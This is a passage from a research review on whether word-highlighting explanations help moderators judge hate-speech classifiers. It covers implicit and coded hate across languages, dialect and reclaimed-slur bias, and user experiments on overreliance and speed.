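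Earlier studies were more pessimistic, but they measured the size of the attributions, which training can easily reduce. Wang and colleagues tested whether larger attributions still went with larger changes after a swap. If a penalty shrinks every group word's score to a tenth, a moderator sees only pale words and may conclude that the classifier is fair, but an auditor can still rank the predictions by score. However, the researchers were trying to make these classifiers fairer, so the result doesn't show that attributions would expose a classifier whose developer set out to deceive an auditor.

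### Slurs and unnamed targets

Wang and colleagues removed comments with slurs or other insulting names for groups, because such words can be good evidence of toxicity. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it excludes reclaimed slurs, where Wang and Song found most of the remaining differences in false alarms. A slur marked red in a friendly post could still be a sign of bias, but the study didn't measure how well attributions would detect that bias. Wang and colleagues also excluded models that reason step by step before answering, because those models' verdicts depended mostly on their own intermediate text rather than on the words of the comment.

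Every comment in the study also had to name a group. A post that attacks "your kind" contains no group name, so one can't measure the name's attribution or swap it for another. Such posts are common among the ones that classifiers miss. In the audit of commercial services, 19 to 28 percent of the missed hateful sentences that the researchers examined were implicit, and another 8 to 15 percent referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name.

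Highlighting the name of a place may not be enough either. Kennedy and colleagues quote a Gab post that recounts how Donald Trump was criticized for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was "simply speaking the truth". The second sentence endorses the insult, although none of its words is hostile. A highlight on "Haiti" would show the subject of the post, but the reader would have to connect the two sentences to see that the writer is attacking the people who live there.

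## Evidence on coded language, dialect and local references

A post can attack people by referring to an event that only some readers remember. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, studied how annotators and classifiers handle such posts in Persian. They collected 10,000 tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. To avoid relying on lists of abusive words, they chose half at random and the other half evenly across the range of an existing classifier's scores. Three native speakers, who had each lived in Iran for over twenty years, labelled every tweet. In hateful tweets, they also marked the shortest passage that justified the label, chose the target from seven categories, and recorded whether the hate and the target were explicit or implicit.

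About 31 percent of the tweets were hateful, and 7 percent of those expressed hate implicitly. The annotators agreed less about which characters to mark in implicit hate than in explicit hate. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 for implicit hate and 0.64 for explicit hate. The table breaks implicit hate down by type. Its last column gives F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3, a language model that Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned on tweets from all ten years.

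| Type of implicit hate | Share | Annotator agreement | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 | 2 |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 | 4 |
| Other indirect hate | 16% | 0.58 | 5 |

The same classifier had an F1 of 84 on explicit hate. The score of 2 is based on only roughly 20 tweets. Seven percent of 3,100 hateful tweets is about 217, a fifth of those went into the test set, and about half of that fifth contain a cultural reference. Another sample could easily have given a score of 0 or 10, but a score close to 84 would have been very unlikely.

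The annotators disagreed about cultural references mainly because some recognized allusions that others missed. All three were women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

### What a perfect highlight leaves out

One tweet the classifier missed warns some unnamed people to stop talking about religion and continues, in translation, "when they hug Chávez's mother, this whole crowd is all the same!" If a highlight marked exactly "hug Chávez's mother", an outsider would know where to look, but the words literally describe a kind act.

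To see the attack, the reader has to know that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then president of Iran, embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at the Venezuelan president's funeral, and that this caused a religious controversy in Iran, where strict believers hold that a man shouldn't touch a woman outside his family. The tweet then reads as an accusation of hypocrisy. Even with this background, it is still unclear whether "this whole crowd" means Ahmadinejad's circle or Iran's religious politicians in general, and the highlight doesn't show which.

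Even a reader who knows all this could doubt that the tweet is hate speech. Bokaei and colleagues count hostility towards political groups as hate, and about 76 percent of the hate in their data has a political target. A platform with a narrower policy would probably leave many of these tweets up.

Highlights should help more with some other implicit tweets. One, addressed to "British-bred mullahs", includes the question "what colour rope do you prefer", and the annotators marked the words about the rope. The classifier missed this tweet too, but a moderator who saw "rope" highlighted in a message to clerics might well guess that it refers to hanging.

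Bokaei and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could mark the right passage, using only hateful tweets. Llama 3 had a token F1 of 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate. It marked nothing in 80 percent of its failures on implicit hate, and in another 12 percent it marked the wrong words, typically a name or an emotional word. These passages are the model's own predictions, not attributions. An attribution tool that scales its colours within each post would rarely leave a tweet blank, so a moderator might see a misleading highlight where Llama 3 marked nothing.

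Names appear in 43 percent of the passages that annotators marked in implicit hate and 13 percent of those they marked in explicit hate. But the person a tweet mentions isn't always the one it attacks. One tweet mourns Mahsa Amini, whose death became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022, and attacks the Iranian state. It calls some people "bastards" and wonders what they did to "this girl". The classifier detected hate but gave gender as the target, apparently because of "this girl". Highlighting those words could be entirely faithful to the classifier and still direct the moderator to the person the writer is mourning. Tweets that don't name their target make up 35 percent of the hateful tweets but about 58 percent of the classifier's mistakes about targets.

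A model with more general knowledge may do better. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, flagged a tweet that the fine-tuned models missed, which mocks former president Hassan Rouhani by referring to his campaign symbol, a key. But it also flagged a harmless joke that the nuclear deal was so great that people are "still searching for its results". Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 partly solves the problem, because implicit hate made up 22 percent of the hate it missed, against 31 percent for Llama 3. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 was less accurate overall, with an F1 of 68 against 79. Implicit hate may be a smaller share of its misses only because it missed more explicit hate.

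Local knowledge also goes out of date. A classifier trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of at least 88 on tweets from 2021 and 2022, but below 58 on those from 2013 and 2014. Bokaei and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the early tweets' more varied vocabulary, which included more names.

### The claim about cultural cues in Hinglish

Qureshi and colleagues claim that gradient and attention methods capture cultural cues in implicit anti-Muslim hate specifically. Each row below gives the best token F1 that a method reached against human rationales, using a separate classifier trained with the same method that later explained it. Gradient × Input multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient.

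| Method | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Attention was far ahead on English, but on Hinglish, where South Asian cultural cues should matter most, LIME scored about twice as high as any other method. In discussing these numbers, Qureshi and colleagues suggest that LIME captures Hinglish cues better. In their conclusion, however, they credit the gradient and attention methods, and in an appendix they describe attention as the best match for annotators on both datasets, which the table contradicts.

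LIME's lead doesn't prove that it captures culture either, since annotators also mark ordinary insults. The data can't show whether any of the methods captures culture. The Hinglish dataset has a label for hate based on religion but none for hate against Muslims, and the researchers merged all its labels into harmful and harmless. In the English dataset, 15 percent of the posts explicitly target Muslims, but there are no separate scores for those posts. There are also no separate scores for implicit hate in either language.

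It is also unclear whether the training improved the explanations, because Qureshi and colleagues give no explanation scores for the ordinary classifier. Its F1 for detecting harmful Hinglish posts was 0.83, and the four trained versions scored 0.84 or 0.85.

The methods didn't agree on which words mattered. Qureshi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank all words in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The highest value was about 0.45, between attention and Gradient × Input, which means the two methods put about 73 percent of word pairs in the same order if there are no ties. LIME's agreement with the others was near zero or negative. A moderator would need to know which of these highlights, if any, show cultural cues.

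A fairer test would use posts whose meaning depends on a known allusion. Readers who understand the allusion could mark the words that express it, and researchers could then check whether a method highlights those words more than ordinary insults.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Outsiders can also see abuse where there is none. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The labels in the datasets were part of the problem. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

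If annotators misread a dialect and mark harmless words as reasons for calling a post abusive, a highlight that repeats their mistake gets a good plausibility score.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found the same bias in toxic-bert, a more recent and widely used open classifier. On average, it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than text in Standard American English, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher. These averages don't show how many harmless posts a platform would flag, which depends on the threshold it sets. Ghimire considers the threshold the greater concern, because a seemingly neutral cutoff turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

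Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of pride. HateCheck, for example, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as a harmless sentence and "That's only natural for a queer like you" as a hateful one. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four classifiers in the original HateCheck study were right about only 18 to 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same classifiers were almost always right about harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

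If a classifier flags the sentence about queer rights, the highlight will probably fall on "queer". A moderator who knows how the community uses the word can quickly see the mistake, but for one who knows it only as an insult, the highlight is another reason to remove the post.

Classifiers also do worse when the writer belongs to the group a slur targets. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, cites an earlier test of Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers, on sentences with reclaimed queer slurs. F1 was 0.25 for in-group speech and 0.59 for out-group speech. Some of that gap could be because harmful posts are rare in in-group speech, since F1 tends to fall when there are few to find.

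Sabadin and colleagues also ran their own test in eleven languages, comparing hateful sentences that contain no slurs, swearing or open insults with harmless sentences that look hateful, such as replies that quote abuse to condemn it. Each score below is the probability that a system ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is on a comparable scale.

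| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models were much better in nine of the languages but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77 percent of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 9 percent in English.

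These systems are built to check requests to chatbots, so moderating posts is outside their intended use. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety systems, though it made none of those tested. The test sentences are short and probably need less local knowledge than the Persian tweets, so the results for Arabic and Hindi may reflect language more than culture.

Some studies infer cultural understanding from accuracy alone. In *AraBERT-based approach for detecting Arabic cyberbullying in Facebook comments*, Hithnawi, Hamarsheh and Maree (2025) report 92 percent accuracy for a classifier trained on Arabic comments. They conclude that it captures the nuances of Arabic cyberbullying, and they list several sarcastic comments as illustrations. They note that slurs vary by country, region, tribe and sect but give no separate results for any dialect, so the classifier could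 have reached that average by doing very well in some dialects and badly in others.

### Disagreement within and between communities

One possible remedy is to ask people from the community concerned. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for three slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have partly reclaimed. Twenty-one members of these communities each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. They said how the writer was using the slur and whether they would report the post as hate speech.

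The annotators agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Telling annotators to assume that the writer belonged to the group hardly helped, with agreement about reporting at 0.18, compared with 0.15 when they assumed the writer was an outsider. In interviews, annotators linked their judgments to their own experiences with the words.

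The study is small, and all the annotators came through networks for people in AI research. They also saw single posts without the surrounding conversation, and more context might have raised their agreement. Still, agreement this low makes it hard to establish a single correct highlight for such posts, because the majority view of three annotators depends heavily on which three take part.

Chance and colleagues also compared the judgments with Perspective API's scores. For the n-word and the f-word, the scores were closer to what annotators would report if the writer were an outsider. A highlight based on those scores would therefore explain a reading of the post as an outsider's, and viewers could not tell this from the colours.

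Readers in different countries also disagree substantially over labels, according to work by Lee and colleagues that Chance and colleagues cite. In Lee and colleagues' cross-cultural dataset, CREHate, the main causes were different readings of sarcasm and personal biases on divisive topics. Chance and colleagues also cite findings that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated annotators.

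People who share a language may also disagree about what counts as hateful. French is the only language in the table above where native speakers scored below two of the models. They scored lower because they labelled as hateful 55 percent of the French sentences that the test classed as harmless, not because the models understood French unusually well.

Annotators' attitudes, as well as their backgrounds, affect what they judge to be toxic. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. A classifier trained on their rationales could therefore learn to highlight harmless dialect and overlook attacks on its speakers. A platform should find out who marked the words before using highlights trained to match human rationales.

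### Code words

A rope stood for execution in the Persian tweet, but "roping" means suicide on Incels, a misogynistic forum. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models understand the vocabulary of Incels and Stormfront. One post describes a film about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". "Going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3 translated "going ER" as experiencing extreme distress or rage, and "roping" as forming romantic relationships. A highlight on "ER" would mark the right word without showing a moderator that the post refers to mass murder.

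De Kock and colleagues tested recognition and understanding separately. For recognition, models had to decide whether a word belonged to the forum's special vocabulary. The best F1 was 80 for Incels and 64 for Stormfront. Many words on Incels are easy to spot because they reuse parts such as "-cel", "maxx" and "chad". Without these words, the best F1 for Incels fell to 71.

To test understanding, the study had Llama 3.3 define the words, and experts in the groups' rhetoric checked the definitions. The model defined 45 percent of the Incels words correctly when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90 percent when given full instructions and ten posts that used the word. For Stormfront, it reached 74 percent with ten posts. Stormfront uses more acronyms and symbols, such as "KLASP", a Ku Klux Klan abbreviation for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and ordinary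 examples are unlikely to reveal what the letters stand for, however many the model is given.

These models are now quite old, and newer ones may know more of the words. Even so, the gain from examples suggests it would be useful to let moderators click on a highlighted word and see other posts that use it. This wouldn't always work. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten of the example posts were about actual helicopters.

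Coded words are good evidence of where a writer spends time online but weaker evidence of what a particular post means. Another Incels post, for example, advises readers to "gymcel", which just means to exercise. If a classifier learned to treat the forum's vocabulary as abusive, its highlights would make this advice look sinister.

People writing in Chinese also hide words in other ways. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts implicit hate into six types: irony, metaphor, puns, abbreviations, idioms and argot (the private vocabulary of a group). Some writers replace the word for "bitch" with two harmless characters that sound almost the same, and others write "txl", the initials of the romanized word for homosexuality. The phrase "little fairy" was once a compliment for a beautiful woman and is now a common misogynistic insult.

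Highlights should be more useful for some of these types than for others. A pun or an abbreviation is in one place, so a highlight can at least show the moderator what to look up, but irony often can't be located in any one part of a post. People also find the types hard to tell apart. Three annotators who sorted 200 Chinese posts had a kappa of only 0.43. Wei and colleagues nevertheless found that giving language models descriptions of the types improved their detection of implicit hate in both Chinese and English.

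### Readable labels and fluent explanations

Speakers of right-to-left languages may have a more basic problem, which is that they can't read the words in SHAP and LIME plots, as described earlier. Zia and Malik ran their text-recognition test on 200 words per language, before and after the plotting library's update in June 2026. They also tested a common workaround, in which developers join and reorder the letters themselves before plotting. The table gives the character error rates.

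| Language | Default, before | Workaround, before | Default, after | Workaround, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The update made the default plots much better in all four languages. The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu probably come from the recognition software, which also misread correctly drawn words. But the update broke the workaround, because the library now reorders letters that the developer has already reordered. A team that had used the workaround could therefore install the update and get unreadable labels again without any error message.

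Zia and Malik's own software avoids this and gives the same results with both versions, but its plots still run from left to right. They tested everything with software, not human readers, and readable labels don't guarantee that a moderator understands the plot.

The software can also turn attributions into sentences by giving a large language model the post, the classifier's label and the highest-scoring words with their scores. The model then writes a short explanation in the reader's language. In one example, an important word in a violent Urdu post is "kafir", or infidel. According to the model's explanation, the writer uses the word for religious enemies, and the surrounding sentence incites violence against them.

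The language model's explanation is much closer to what a moderator wants to know, but it doesn't come from the attribution. The classifiers in the study only add up weights for words and two-word phrases, so they have no representation of religious conflict. The language model adds that knowledge after reading the post. Its explanation may well be right about the post but give a false impression of how the classifier reached its decision.

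Zia and Malik themselves warn that the explanations are "fluent by construction" and may seem authoritative whether or not the attributions are faithful. They advise readers to treat the explanations as a presentation of the attributions, not as evidence about the classifier. They did not test whether the explanations were accurate or useful.

### Adding a dictionary

A dictionary is a sensible first source for the missing knowledge. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built vocabularies of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the characteristic it targets, such as religion or sexual orientation. A language model wrote the descriptions, and two legal experts checked all the Greek entries and a tenth of the English and French ones.

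The system checks each post in two ways. One part searches for terms from the vocabulary and gives a language model the post and the matching entries. The model classifies whether the writer is using the term offensively and generates an explanation. This step matters for words like the Greek "adelfí", which can mean sister or nun but is also an insult for gay men. The other part uses a language model, without the vocabulary, to detect attacks on people's identity. The system flags the post if either part flags it, and if both do, a language model merges their explanations.

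Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 tweets, which 18 volunteers from organizations concerned with hate speech and digital rights had labelled. These are the F1 scores for the language model alone and for the full system, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 and smaller models based on Llama:

| Language | Claude alone | Claude with vocabulary | Llama alone | Llama with vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
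| English | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The vocabulary helped in five of the six comparisons, most of all with the weaker model in French. Adding a second detector helps catch more hate but usually also causes more false alarms. Here that increase was often small. With Claude in English, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught rose from 76 to 89 percent, while precision fell only from 93 to 92 percent.

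It is less clear that the cultural knowledge in the entries produced the gain. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the list of terms, and a bare list might have produced much of the gain by drawing the model's attention to particular words. Liartis and colleagues also argue that the vocabulary is especially valuable for rare and new terms. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their overall scores don't fully show it.

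The volunteers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For how well they explained the hate, Claude's explanations averaged 4.24 in English and 4.45 in French, but only 3.35 in Greek. The Greek explanations still scored 4.12 for fluency. Liartis and colleagues attribute the lower Greek ratings mainly to false alarms, where the model explained hate in text that contained none. A moderator who took fluent writing as a sign of good reasoning would be misled most often in Greek, for which the system has the fewest entries.

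These ratings compare Claude with the Llama-based models, not explanations with and without the vocabulary. The raters were the people who had labelled the tweets, and they worked on online abuse, so they probably understood most of the posts already. To find out whether the entries teach anything, researchers would have to show them to people who don't know the terms and check whether those people then judge the posts more accurately.

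A vocabulary can explain words with unusual meanings, so it would cover "roping" and perhaps "little fairy". It would not help with "hug Chávez's mother", because every word has its ordinary meaning and the reader needs to know about a funeral to understand the phrase.

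## Experiments in which people judge posts with highlighted words

Even a highlight that doesn't explain an allusion could help a moderator notice a classifier's mistake. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same posts, showing highlights to only one group, and comparing their decisions. Most participants in such experiments are proxy moderators, meaning crowdworkers or students acting as moderators.

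If a classifier judges the chosen posts correctly more often than the participants do, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy, even a highlight that explains nothing. The results would then hardly show overreliance, which means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. An experiment can measure overreliance well only if it includes many posts that the classifier gets wrong.

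### A classifier that was usually wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed their experiment around this problem. They asked 108 crowdworkers whether they personally considered comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages toxic. There were 96 comments, each rated by 54 people. Another 480 crowdworkers then read 48 comments each and guessed what share of the raters had called each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. This second group earned five cents per correct guess on top of their basic pay.

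The classifier chose the correct answer from the four options for 86 percent of unselected comments from this source. Carton and colleagues chose comments so that, according to older labels, it would be right on only half of them. According to the new ratings, it was right on only 37.5 percent. The researchers warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

The highlights came from an attention model, not from SHAP or LIME. One network selects words, and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words appeared in a single shade of red. Comments that the model classified as harmless usually had no red words.

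Six groups of 80 participants took part, and only four of the groups saw the classifier's answer. The "partial" highlights marked only the most toxic passage. The "dictionary" highlights marked words that a much simpler classifier treats as toxic regardless of context.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Misses | False alarms | Seconds per comment | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
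| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 | 1.51 |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 | 1.49 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 | 1.48 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 | 1.51 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 | 1.56 |
| Prediction and dictionary highlights | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 | 1.50 |

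Accuracy is the share of comments for which participants chose the right quarter, so random guessing would give 0.25. Misses and false alarms concern only whether most raters found the comment toxic. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's averages, as explained below.

Highlights did not help people use the classifier's advice. When people saw the classifier's prediction, their accuracy was 0.525 without highlights and 0.524 with them. There was room for improvement, because people and the classifier could have corrected each other's mistakes. If those mistakes had been unrelated, a person who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the classifier's would have had an accuracy of about 0.7.

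Participants relied on the classifier. People who never saw its answer agreed with it on 43 percent of the comments, and seeing the answer raised this to 54 percent. It also made them more accurate on comments where the classifier was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Adding red highlights left overall agreement almost unchanged, at 53 percent, so there is no sign that they helped people spot the classifier's mistakes.

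The experiment was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy. It could easily have missed a gain of one or two points, which might still matter to a platform that makes millions of decisions.

Carton and colleagues suggest that participants could probably find the rude words themselves but had difficulty predicting how other people would take them, and the highlights gave no information about that. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence on highlights. It would also explain why the dictionary did about as well as the neural network, although that comparison is not a demanding test, because the classifier labelled about half the comments harmless and those had little or no highlighting in any version.

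### More misses and fewer false alarms

Highlights did change which mistakes people made. Without a prediction on screen, highlights significantly raised the miss rate, from 0.276 to 0.353, and significantly lowered the false alarm rate, from 0.179 to 0.133. With a prediction on screen, the changes went in the same direction but were smaller and not statistically significant.

Signal detection theory offers a way to interpret this. Psychologists use it to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Its measure of ability is

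$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of toxic comments that people recognize, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. People who saw only the comment had a hit rate of 0.724, which gives 0.595 + 0.919 = 1.51. People who also saw highlights had a hit rate of 0.647, which gives 0.377 + 1.112 = 1.49. The result stays between 1.48 and 1.56 in all six groups. It is only approximate because it uses group averages, but it suggests that highlights left people about as good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, and made them more reluctant to call a comment toxic.

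Carton and colleagues think that participants concentrated on the red words and neglected the rest of the comment, which sometimes contained the toxic part. The agreement figures support this. Highlights made people less likely to agree with the classifier when it labelled a comment toxic, but more likely to agree when it labelled one harmless and so highlighted little or nothing. People seem to have questioned the highlighted words more readily than the absence of highlights.

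Readers could take unmarked text as a sign that a post is fine, which is a particular concern when the classifier misses an allusion. This is an inference from how people treated unmarked comments in general, because the Wikipedia experiment did not test allusions separately.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the comments under review is toxic. If the changes in the groups without predictions carried over to 1,000 ordinary comments, 100 of them toxic, people would miss about 8 more toxic comments and wrongly condemn about 41 fewer harmless ones. In a queue of 300 flagged comments, 200 of them toxic, they would miss about 15 more toxic comments and wrongly condemn about 5 fewer harmless ones. Moderators usually review flagged comments. But they also know that the classifier flagged every comment in the queue, and the shift was smaller when participants knew the classifier's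 prediction.

### Time saved and time added

Seeing a prediction increased the time people took per comment from 10.16 to 11.87 seconds, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. With highlights, the time fell to 9.95 seconds. Both differences were significant, but the increase fell just short of significance after Carton and colleagues removed 22 participants with unusually low accuracy.

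Highlights saved time only in comparison with showing the prediction alone. On these comments, people who saw both the prediction and the highlights were about as fast as people who saw only the text, and no more accurate.

It is also unclear why people became faster. The highlights may have helped them see quickly which words influenced the classifier, or people may have stopped thinking sooner. Carton and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest that, when time allows, leaving out explanations may sometimes be better because people then have to work through their disagreement with the classifier.

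Highlights do not always save time. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested LIME highlights on tweets and found that people who saw explanations took longer than people who saw none. They considered this too obvious to report among their main findings. In the Wikipedia experiment, highlights sped people up when they had a separate prediction to weigh. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues' participants knew from the start that the classifier had flagged every tweet, so an explanation gave them more to read without helping them work out what it had decided.

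### Why agreement is a poor measure

Some experiments measure how often people agree with the classifier and treat higher agreement as a benefit. *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, 2023) presents a moderation dashboard for English and German posts. It colours words by their SHAP values, ranks the most influential ones in a bar chart, shows the classifier's confidence, estimates how severe the hate is and lists similar posts.

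Forty volunteers, 34 of them university students, judged posts that came with a suggested label. Depending on the group, the label came from a person, the classifier, a person who had revised the classifier's labels, or the classifier with the dashboard. In German, the dashboard group agreed with its suggestions 76 percent of the time, the highest rate of any group. Geleta and colleagues conclude from this that explanations improve moderators' decisions.

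Agreement can't support that conclusion. For a yes-or-no label, let $m$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $u$ the share of right suggestions that people reject, and $o$ the share of wrong suggestions that they follow, which measures overreliance. Then

$$\text{agreement} = m(1-u) + (1-m)\,o$$

$$\text{accuracy} = m(1-u) + (1-m)(1-o)$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term. Following a wrong suggestion raises agreement and lowers accuracy, so overreliance looks like success in an experiment that records only agreement.

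The German classifier was right on 68 percent of its test posts. Suppose it was also right on 68 of 100 posts in the experiment and people agreed with it on 76. Their own accuracy could then be anywhere from 44 percent, if they followed all 32 wrong suggestions and 44 of the right ones, to 92 percent, if they followed all 68 right suggestions and 8 of the wrong ones. Neither extreme is likely, but the agreement rate alone does not show where in that range their accuracy fell.

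The English results also differed, with the highest agreement, again 76 percent, for labels that a person had revised and lower agreement for the dashboard. The groups were probably very small. The paper reports ten participants per group for each language, but eight groups of ten would need 80 people, and 40 volunteers would average only five per group. In groups that small, one unusually agreeable participant could noticeably change the result.

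Even a clear difference in accuracy would not show that the SHAP colours caused it, because the dashboard group also received several other aids. Some of these may have been misleading. The model that estimated severity was right only 38 percent of the time in English and 48 percent in German. The confidence display used entropy, which normally rises as a classifier becomes less certain, but the paper describes high values as a sign of greater certainty. If the display worked that way, it would have shown the highest confidence when the classifier was least certain.

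Geleta and colleagues could have answered their question with the decisions they already had. They could have compared those decisions with the annotators' labels and counted separately how often people followed right and wrong suggestions. Carton and colleagues did something similar when they compared people's accuracy on comments the classifier got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong.

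### Using explanations to write rules

People can also use explanations to work out where to trust a classifier before making any individual decision. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it". Such a rule applies the model only to comments that contain the word, whereas an ordinary keyword filter, like the one many Reddit communities use, reports all of those comments.

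The approach makes sense because a word can be harmless by itself and still identify comments on which the classifier is reliable. The word "you" alone is no reason to report a comment, but when a Wikipedia comment contained it and the model called the comment toxic, the model was usually right. It had become good at distinguishing personal attacks from other uses of the word. The tables of high-scoring words in cyberbullying research lack this evidence because they don't compare the model's decisions on comments containing a word with the correct labels.

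One group wrote ordinary keyword rules without the model's help. The other three groups saw the model's predictions, either alone, with highlights, or with highlights and a list of the 15 words that the model used most often. As in the Wikipedia experiment by Carton and colleagues, the highlights showed words that one network had selected for another, not SHAP or LIME scores. Half the participants worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, where the model performed much worse (an F1 of about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 on Wikipedia).

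On both sites, the share of reported comments that were toxic was significantly higher with the rules than with the model alone. Adding highlights to the predictions did not make the rules significantly more precise on either site, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small improvement.

On Reddit, people who saw the word list wrote rules that were less precise as a set than those of people who saw only predictions, and less precise than ordinary keyword rules. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list encouraged people to choose common but unreliable words such as "f*ck", which appears in plenty of friendly Reddit comments. This can't be the entire explanation, because 59 percent of people chose that word whether they saw the list or only predictions.

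How the researchers made the list may be more important. They ranked words by how often the model relied on them, not by how often the model was right when it did. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* reports that most of the listed words made good rules on Wikipedia, but only 6 of the 15 beat the unaided model on Reddit. Participants could have checked each word by reading the comments that contained it, but many seem to have treated the list as recommendations, since their rules overlapped with it much more than other people's did. The list also helped them write more rules per minute than people who saw only predictions, but they did worse on Reddit.

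This is overreliance on an explanation. The list accurately described what the model did, and people may have read it as advice about what to do. A platform could reduce the problem by showing beside each word how reliable it has been, for example with the share of flagged comments containing it that moderators later removed.

Lai and colleagues also mention that the moderators of a Reddit community asked them to turn off a version of their model because it reported too many harmless comments. Raising the threshold for flagging comments would not have helped much on the experiment's Reddit data, where only 58 percent of flagged comments were toxic even at a threshold of 0.93.

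### Distress and the people under attack

Highlighting the words that triggered a flag could spare moderators some exposure to abuse, since they may not need to dwell on the rest of the post. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 283 crowdworkers in the United States, roughly half of whom identified as Asian. Each participant judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate connected with Covid-19. Half the flags were wrong according to the dataset's labels.

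One group saw only the tweets, and another saw them with LIME highlights. A third saw a counterfactual explanation, a version of the tweet changed slightly so that the classifier would not flag it. For example, the counterfactual for a tweet about scaring the "chinese virus" replaced "chinese" with "corona". The researchers wrote these versions themselves because language models had produced nonsense or changed the tweets too much.

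Before and after the task, participants rated how strongly they felt each of six negative emotions, such as sadness or anger, on a five-point scale. The total rose by 3.42 points without explanations and by 1.70 with highlights. The difference is fairly small for a total that can vary by 24 points, but it would be valuable if it lasted through a working day.

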